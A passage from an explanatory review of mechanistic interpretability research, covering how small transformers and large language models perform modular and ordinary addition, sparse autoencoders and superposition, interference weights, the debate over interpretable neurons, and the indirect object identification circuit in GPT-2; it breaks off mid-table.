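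To test this, Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the fixed-attention model to a single circle. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the model's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The model's accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The standard transformer reached 100% with three circles, and its logits for the right answer depended much less on the distance between a and b than the fixed-attention model's did.

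Other models were trained with a mixture of fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention increased, the models switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider models needed a larger share to switch. Some models seemed to use the Clock for some circles and the Pizza for others, and many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer models had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12% of models with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and nobody worked out how those models added.

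### One algorithm or two?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disputed this distinction using two of Zhong's models. For each frequency, they collected the inputs to all the neurons that used it. In both the Pizza and the Clock model, over 99% of the variation in these inputs lay in two dimensions, and the inputs formed a disc, as they would if the model had simply added the two embeddings. They concluded that both models use the same representation and that a pure Clock does not arise in practice. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues had already described both kinds of model as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders.

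The disc is strong evidence that the neurons in the two models receive similar inputs. It fits Nanda's finding that two of the four heads together give a and b equal weight, which the Pizza model does by design. But Zhong's main measures compare the models' logits and how they respond to small changes in the embeddings, and models with similar neuron inputs can still differ on these measures. The dispute is about step 2, the least well understood part of the circuit. It doesn't affect Nanda's ablation results, which show that the logits come from waves in a + b, however the neurons produce them.

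### Circles in models trained on text

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The task was ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time and Llama 98%.

Like the one-layer model, these models represent a number with several circles, but they also use a line along which the number increases. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination a helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, meaning that the position on the circle repeats after that many numbers. The frequencies in the one-layer model were arbitrary, but here a period of 10 gives the last digit and a period of 2 tells odd from even. The line also makes sense, because ordinary sums don't wrap around and the model has to track their size.

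Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching the residual stream at the first number. Copying the whole vector from a run with the correct number raised the correct answer's logit by 8.3. Copying only the part that fitted the helix, which takes nine numbers to describe, raised it by 7.2. Copying a polynomial fit with as many terms raised it by only 3.1. Most of the information GPT-J uses about the number therefore lies in the helix.

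In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use the Clock, but they couldn't isolate how the MLP layers combine the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suspect that the layers use trigonometric identities, and note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate this computation either. The evidence for circles at the start and end of the calculation is stronger than the evidence for the Clock in particular, because the Pizza also starts from circles and produces waves in a + b. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

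### Rough size and last digit

Also in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, calculates 36 + 59. Their report in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes paths that run in parallel. One combines approximate values, "near 36" and "near 60", to give a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to give a sum ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

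The middle step on each path works like a table of memorised sums. The model must first have features for particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and can then combine those into a feature for the sum. As in Shlegeris's example with four texts, adding the separate effects of the two numbers isn't enough. If a feature for "the sum is 5" only added these effects and was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't sum to 5.

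Interventions reported in a companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread support the separation of the paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, so only the last digit changed and the size was still about right. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98 but not the 91, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

The features for last digits are also active outside arithmetic problems. The "6 plus 9" feature was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, however, Haiku described the method taught in schools, in which you carry the 1.

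Haiku's last-digit path does modular addition with a modulus of 10 instead of 113. The companion paper describes its findings as consistent with a Clock that works separately in each period, since the features look like more and less precise versions of it. But some important features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, don't correspond to any wave. The one-layer model also didn't need a path for rough size, because a number's size has no meaning when addition wraps around.

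### Adding months

Questions about months test more directly whether the one-layer circuit carries over to language models. "What month is six months after August?" is addition modulo 12, and Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding angles on the circle.

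They showed this by patching between tasks. Copying the relevant part of layer 18 from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt made Llama output 14, and copying it from "6+8=" into a month question made Llama output February. Llama represented sums of 3 and 15 differently at this point, even though both mean March. They would have looked the same if the model had added angles on a circle of 12 months. When Llama gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the patch still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

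This step shares much of the one-layer circuit's design. Llama computes the sum separately on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 6 + 8, where the positions on these three circles are 0, 4 and 4. Different neurons handle different periods, as in Nanda's model. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total, that carry out most of the computation for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Accuracy was still 86% when they were the only neurons left in the layer's MLP. Removing just the two neurons with a period of 2 moved probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

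Moving the model's position on the circles also changed its answer, but only when the circles were made about ten times larger than normal. Other parts of the model probably influence the answer too. The study covers only one model, and the 28 neurons may not include those that handle the largest periods.

Llama correctly answered 82% of month questions with steps of up to a year, but surprisingly could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. Most of its errors on the month questions came when the answer went past December, where it has to turn a sum such as 14 into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how it does this. The one-layer model did not need this step because it represented numbers on a circle.

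## A one-layer language model with neurons

Researchers could make sense of the 512 neurons in the modular-addition model because most of them each handle a single frequency. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, also with 512 neurons, on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text and studied it. They considered it, in a sense, the simplest language model they really did not understand.

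### Why neurons stopped the 2021 method

Path expansion turns a one-layer attention-only model into tables by multiplying matrices. An MLP layer adds one more term to the logits:

W_U W_2 ReLU(W_1 x + b_1)

One can still multiply the matrices on each side of the ReLU. W_U W_2 is a table of how much each neuron adds to each logit, and W_1 W_E is a table of how much each token adds to each neuron's input. But one cannot multiply these two tables together, because the ReLU comes between them.

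Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1.5 and each of two tokens adds 1 to its input. The neuron outputs ReLU(−0.5) = 0 if only one of the tokens is present and ReLU(0.5) = 0.5 if both are. Each token's effect depends on whether the other is present, so a table can't list a separate effect for each token.

The alternative is to work out what each neuron's activity means and treat the neurons as intermediate steps. That mostly failed in this model. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

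### Six features in four neurons

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more features than dimensions. Here is a small invented case, in which four neurons represent six kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 and 2 |
| Hebrew | 1 and 3 |
| DNA sequences | 1 and 4 |
| Base64 (data encoded as letters and digits) | 2 and 3 |
| Korean | 2 and 4 |
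| LaTeX | 3 and 4 |

Each active neuron has the value 1 and the rest are 0. Neuron 1 looks polysemantic, since it is active for Arabic, Hebrew and DNA. But a later component can still identify Arabic by computing ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1), which is 1 for Arabic and 0 for the other five.

The scheme fails when two kinds of text occur together. Hebrew with Korean activates all four neurons, so the Arabic detector gives 1 with no Arabic present. Superposition therefore helps only if the features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. If each feature is active on one token in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about one in 400 of the cases where any is active. Without this sparsity, the interference cancels any gain from the extra features, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes.

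A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise gives the other three tokens equal probability, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and training favours this arrangement because the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

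This argument came out of a failed attempt to prevent superposition. The Anthropic group had trained models in which few neurons are active at once, in the extreme case only one, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The group decided instead to train an ordinary model and separate its features afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to describe the activity of the first using a few features at a time. Let x be the 512 neuron values at one token. The autoencoder computes the activity of each feature i, and then rebuilds x from those activities:

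f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i d_i

Each d_i is a direction of length 1 in the space of neuron values, and b_d and b_e are biases. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activity, and the constant λ determines how heavily.

The four-neuron example shows how this penalty can help the autoencoder find the right features. Arabic text gives x = (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder with one feature per neuron would need two features with activity 1, for a total of 2. With a single Arabic feature in the direction (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, it needs an activity of only √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower.

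Recovering thousands of feature activities from 512 numbers is generally impossible because there are more unknowns than equations, but it can be done when nearly all the activities are zero. More powerful algorithms exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might recover features the transformer couldn't access. The autoencoder is structured much like an MLP layer, so it should have similar limits.

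They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of neuron activity, and mostly studied one with 4,096.

### An Arabic feature

One of the 4,096 features is active mainly on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where the feature is active. That share is 25% at the lowest activity levels and 98% at high levels. The feature misses some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature is active.

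The autoencoder is trained only on neuron activity, not on the neurons' effects on the logits, so the logits can provide a separate test. Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature in an Arabic passage, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting a full stop. When they gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, it generated text that matched the feature's interpretation.

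Inspecting neurons one at a time would not have revealed the Arabic feature. Its direction includes 27 neurons with coefficients of magnitude at least 0.1, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Languages rarely occur together, so they are good candidates for superposition. A second transformer, trained from a different random initialization, had a very similar Arabic feature, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

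The researchers chose this feature, and others for DNA, base64 and Hebrew, because they were easy to check. To see whether typical features are also interpretable, one of the researchers rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Each sample covered one part of the range from weak to strong activity, because polysemantic neurons often look interpretable if one examines only their strongest responses. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

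A similar test on a larger scale used Anthropic's Claude. Given an explanation of a feature or neuron, Claude had to predict whether that feature or neuron raises a particular token's logit. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### How much the features explain

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron values with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose 21% as much as it did when they set all the neurons to zero. They reported this as recovering 79% of the MLP layer's contribution. The largest autoencoder recovered 94.5%.

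These percentages look better than they should, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction seems good by comparison. Leo Gao made this objection in a reply to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), where Bushnaq proposed measuring the damage in training compute instead. By that measure, putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model's residual stream usually made the model predict only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The one-layer model's 79% might also look much worse by this measure.

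The features might also come only from patterns in the text, not from the model. As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a copy of their transformer with randomly shuffled weights. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. This is reassuring, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points to cases in which autoencoders, and even causal analyses, gave plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-scan experiment that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The features' effects on the logits are better evidence than the ratings of what activates them, because the autoencoder wasn't trained on those effects.

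Researchers soon applied sparse autoencoders and related methods to large models. By 2025 Anthropic was training dictionaries (sets of features) with tens of millions of features, according to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025).

### Interference weights

Even a perfect list of features would not make a model's weights easy to read. In the four-neuron example, suppose each neuron adds 1 to the logits of tokens from all three kinds of text it helps represent. Arabic text activates neurons 1 and 2, which together add 2 to the logits of Arabic tokens. But neuron 1 also adds 1 to the logits of Hebrew and DNA tokens, and neuron 2 adds 1 to the logits of base64 and Korean tokens.

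The virtual weight from the Arabic feature to Hebrew tokens is therefore 1, but it serves no purpose and exists only because the two features share a neuron. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They had seen signs of these weights in the 2023 model. The Arabic features of the two transformers both had large weights to Arabic tokens, but their weights to other tokens agreed much less. The same pattern appeared in a toy model whose correct weights were known, where two versions with different random starts agreed on the useful weights but not on the interference weights.

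For the base64 feature, the apparently useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so researchers could not separate them by ignoring every weight below some size.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found specific interference weights in a trained transformer and measured the harm they do. Their one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. It has four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, and no biases or layer normalisation. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP layer's output from its input. Then they multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and logits:

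| Virtual weights | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| From the current token or position to logits | 21.0 |
| From the current token or position to features | 21.0 |
| From features to logits | 16.8 |
| From attended tokens or positions to logits, through each head | 83.9 |
| From attended tokens or positions to features, through each head | 83.9 |
| Attention scores, for each head | 104.9 |
| Total | 331.4 |

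With a correction for the transcoder's errors, these 331 million virtual weights give exactly the same output as the original model. But training could not set them independently, because they are products of much smaller matrices.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The training text included capitalised titles of academic papers, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE (a chemical that carries signals between nerves and muscles). After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". Each of its three main paths gives a different token the highest score (" Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP layer), but "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high.

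The direct path combines the effects of the token and its position. For the token "IN" alone, the largest virtual weight is on "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

Turner and colleagues use two measures to identify weights like this one. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to each logit, and p the model's output probabilities. Then

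effectiveness = ½ × the average of Var_p(a)

where Var_p is the variance when each token counts in proportion to its probability. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the output with the weight and without it. For a weight w from the current token to the logit of token j, the variance is w² p_j (1 − p_j) whenever the current token is present. A large weight to a token with almost no chance of coming next therefore has little effect.

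Helpfulness is the average amount by which the loss rises when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, each occurrence contributes

ln(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−w))), plus w if j really is the next token.

The logarithm is negative for a positive weight, so the weight has a cost whenever j is wrong. With invented numbers, and averaging only over occurrences of "IN", the two measures might look like this:

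| Next token | Weight | Model's probability | How often it is right | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| utions | 3 | 0.01% | never | 0.00045 | −0.000095 |
| E | 2 | 10% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The weight to "utions" is larger, but it has 400 times less effect, and that small effect is harmful. In the real model, it is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Other paths suppress "utions" so strongly that the error does little harm. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the others near the top were also plausible upper-case continuations.

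A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it is helpful. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights to Arabic script. Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain near the top.

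Weights into a feature can be misleading too, if a person reads only the largest positive ones. One feature is active on newlines, mostly in repeated lines of code that declare variables. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancel. Its largest negative weights come from spaces and other whitespace. Attention signals that the text is code at both newlines and spaces, and the negative weights keep the feature off at the spaces.

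### Still too many weights

Most of the 331 million weights have little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70% raises it by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raises it by less than 0.1. Choosing which weights to remove by size instead raises the loss much more. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and within each type, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

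But keeping 15% of the weights still leaves about 50 million. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer, the remaining model's predictions became much worse.

They also estimated how many weights are helpful, using a random sample of 7,765. Of these, 47.6% had positive helpfulness, which would be about 158 million weights in the whole model. Some of these values are too close to zero to be sure of, but tens of millions of weights are still clearly helpful, compared with 2.9 million original parameters. Accounting for 90% of the total helpfulness takes about 2.4% of all weights, or 8 million, and accounting for 99% takes 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates come from removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have different effects.

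Elhage and colleagues produced tables too large for a person to understand, and adding neurons makes the problem worse. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. If the model treats tokens partly as members of groups, such as languages or parts of speech, a description in terms of those groups might need far fewer weights. Some of the transcoder's features are still polysemantic, and the four heads may be too.

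### Goodfire's case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, wrote *Zoom In* with Chris Olah and others. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field was wrong to explain polysemantic neurons by superposition and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

Part of Cammarata's case concerns the original vision examples. According to an account of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026), the InceptionV1 neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. *Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata says no later neuron uses that combination. When he retrained the network with more recent architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last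 layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and didn't mix unrelated things.

Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models acquire extra meanings that develop from an earlier one. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

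Neurons in recent models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is called a "pole". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary, and he says they depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job. Earlier results were far lower. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variation for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons.

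Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave Goodfire's argument more experimental support. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activity in the experts' neurons raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a separate model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. Simulating a neuron's strong activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

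The 95% figure is less impressive than the simulation result, because random text rarely resembles the text that activates a selective neuron. The simulation has to reproduce the neuron's activation on each token accurately enough for the model to use.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, also supports part of this view. It examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the output "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still have different meanings in different texts, so this figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%.

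### Evidence against clean neurons

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone tracing a single prediction through the largest model would have to describe many neurons, even if each description were simple.

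Goodfire's figure of 7.8% kept also leaves out the shared expert, a part of each MLP layer that processes every token. Counting it raises the share to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% when all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The group has not yet checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model.

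Much of the disagreement with the 2023 ratings concerns weak activity. Bricken and colleagues deliberately rated neurons across their whole range. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on the extremes, roughly the top and bottom 3%, because these have most of the effect on later parts of the model. If weak activity is unimportant, the 2023 test was too strict. But a 2.9% increase in loss may not be negligible, because a small change in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. Bushnaq objected to the scores of autoencoders for the same reason.

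The 2023 model may also be unusually crowded, with only 512 neurons for everything in its training text. Cammarata's account predicts broad categories in such a model, but no obvious category covers citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. The argument about a single neuron and four features fits this example better, because it explains how unrelated meanings can share a neuron without superposition.

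The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions still work on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to bypass its safeguards. In his exchange with Shlegeris, Olah was also concerned about unusual inputs.

*Media Monitor* reports that other researchers gave MIT Technology Review mixed reactions to Cammarata's essay. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, whose group could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

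Interference weights would remain even if every neuron had a clear meaning. The weight from "IN" to "utions" connects a token to a logit without passing through any neuron or feature, so it doesn't depend on whether neurons or features are the right unit. Neurons in different layers of a large model are also connected through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. The virtual weights between them are products of the same kind, and a large one could be just as meaningless even if both neurons were easy to describe.

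## Indirect object identification in a two-head model and in GPT-2

Researchers have studied a small language task, indirect object identification, in a toy transformer, GPT-2 and several larger models. The task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. A model can find the answer by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice and giving the remaining one.

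In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, identifies the indirect object. They generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the subject's name 99.3% of the time. The average gap, which they call the logit difference, was 3.56.

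### Path patching

Activation patching can show that a head matters without showing which later component uses its output. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find out. It changes a head's output along one route and leaves the other routes alone. The end of the route, called the receiver, can be the final logits or an input to another head, such as its query. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Save every head's output in both runs.
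2. Run the original sentence again, but give the head under study its output from the other version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and let the MLP layers compute as usual.
3. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the saved value in the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with its normal value.

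Suppose head A affects the answer only by changing where head B attends. Ordinary patching of A lowers the logit difference. Path patching from A to the logits has no effect, because step 2 freezes B, but path patching from A to B's query lowers the logit difference. The researchers started from the logits and worked backwards in this way, averaging each test over at least 200 pairs of sentences.

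### The 26 heads

They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. As before, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the first "John" onto the "and" after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to that "and" and write the position of the first "John" |
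| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Move this information from the second "John" to the final "to" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little unless the name movers are missing |

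The name movers give the right name 59% of their attention on average. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV weights and the unembedding. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers suppress names just as reliably. The researchers speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

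The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, which is Q-composition. When the researchers patched this route, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads might pass on which name to avoid (a token signal) or where it is (a position signal). To separate the two, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Random new names in the same places keep only the position signal, while swapping the first two names reverses it. These are the resulting logit differences:

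| Token signal | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results fit 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token quite well, where each signal is 1 if intact, −1 if reversed and 0 if random. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of token identity. Adding words before the sentence changed almost nothing, so the position signal is probably the distance between the two "John" tokens.

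In a toy model, an induction head at the second "John" would predict "and". Induction heads have an unexpected role in GPT-2, where the S-inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the weights produce this behavior. They also didn't explain the role of the MLP layers, although ablating every MLP layer after the first gives a logit difference of −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name.

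### Backup heads

When Wang's group ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The negative name movers subtracted less, and other heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. These eight heads are called "backup name movers", but only four resemble name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and the remaining two mainly track the subject. The group guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

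Later studies tried to explain why other heads compensate when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation. These heads lower name logits that earlier heads have raised, so they have less to suppress without the name movers. The backup heads compensate differently. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) proposes that the name movers normally remove a signal that would make later heads copy the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that backup head 10.6 attends to the right name even in the intact model, but its direct contribution to the logit difference rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed.

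Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such heads don't switch on at all. Instead of removing a component, they varied the strength λ of the signal it carries, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no preference between the two answers) to −1 (reversed). A later head's contribution then roughly follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

With invented values of 0.2 for "own" and −0.15 for γ, the head contributes 0.05 normally and 0.2 when the signal is gone. The head was already opposing the signal, and ablation only ended that opposition, though the increase looks like a backup starting up. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on this task fit the line, and all seven had a negative γ. A line fits many smooth responses over a short range, so this result is stronger evidence against a sudden switch in those heads than for the exact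 formula.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit in three ways. To measure faithfulness, they ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they describe as 87% of its performance. In an early version of this test, they averaged over the original kind of sentence. Those averages still contained the information that a name was repeated, so ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to have little effect.

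A circuit with only 13 of the heads, none of them backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1, so faithfulness alone doesn't justify including the other 13.

A completeness test can reveal parts of the model that a faithful explanation leaves out. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough, an explanation that includes only one is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that circuit from both the explanation and the model, the model still works and the explanation has nothing left. The researchers removed the same heads from their circuit and from GPT-2, and compared the results. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes gave similar results in both, while the 13-head circuit did much worse on this test. But a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes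 (one was 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9), and the researchers couldn't tell from them what the circuit was missing.

Minimality requires that removing each head affect performance once some set of other heads is gone. All 26 heads passed, but removing either of two backup heads changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of its original value.

Miller and colleagues found that the 87% score, like the docstring circuit's, depends heavily on how the ablation is done. When one of the original authors later applied causal scrubbing, about 50% of the logit difference remained, and 22% under a stricter hypothesis.

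Still, the explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 gave the subject a higher probability than the correct name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. The researchers admitted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

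### Two heads and eight tokens

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence has a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker at which the model must give the name that was not repeated. Six names make 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The models have an eight-token vocabulary, an eight-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP layers or layer normalisation.

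A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 0.5. A short calculation shows why, if we assume the head treats all names alike. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the attention from the marker to the three names. These weights are then the same for every sequence. If the head copies what it attends to, it needs

w₁ > w₂ + w₃ for "John Mary Mary", where the answer is John, and

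w₂ > w₁ + w₃ for "John Mary John", where the answer is Mary.

Adding these gives 0 > 2w₃, which is impossible. At best, the head can ignore the third name and split its attention between the first two. If it instead lowers the logits of the names it attends to, the repeated name's logit falls the most, but the four names that aren't in the sequence end up with the highest logits.

With two heads, each half as wide so that the number of parameters stays the same, the model got all 60 sequences right. The first head attends to the first two names and copies both. The second head's output points mostly along the difference between the right name and the wrong one. These invented numbers illustrate the cancellation for "John Mary John", if the second head attends to the third name:

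| | Mary | John | Each of the other four names |
|---|---|---|---|
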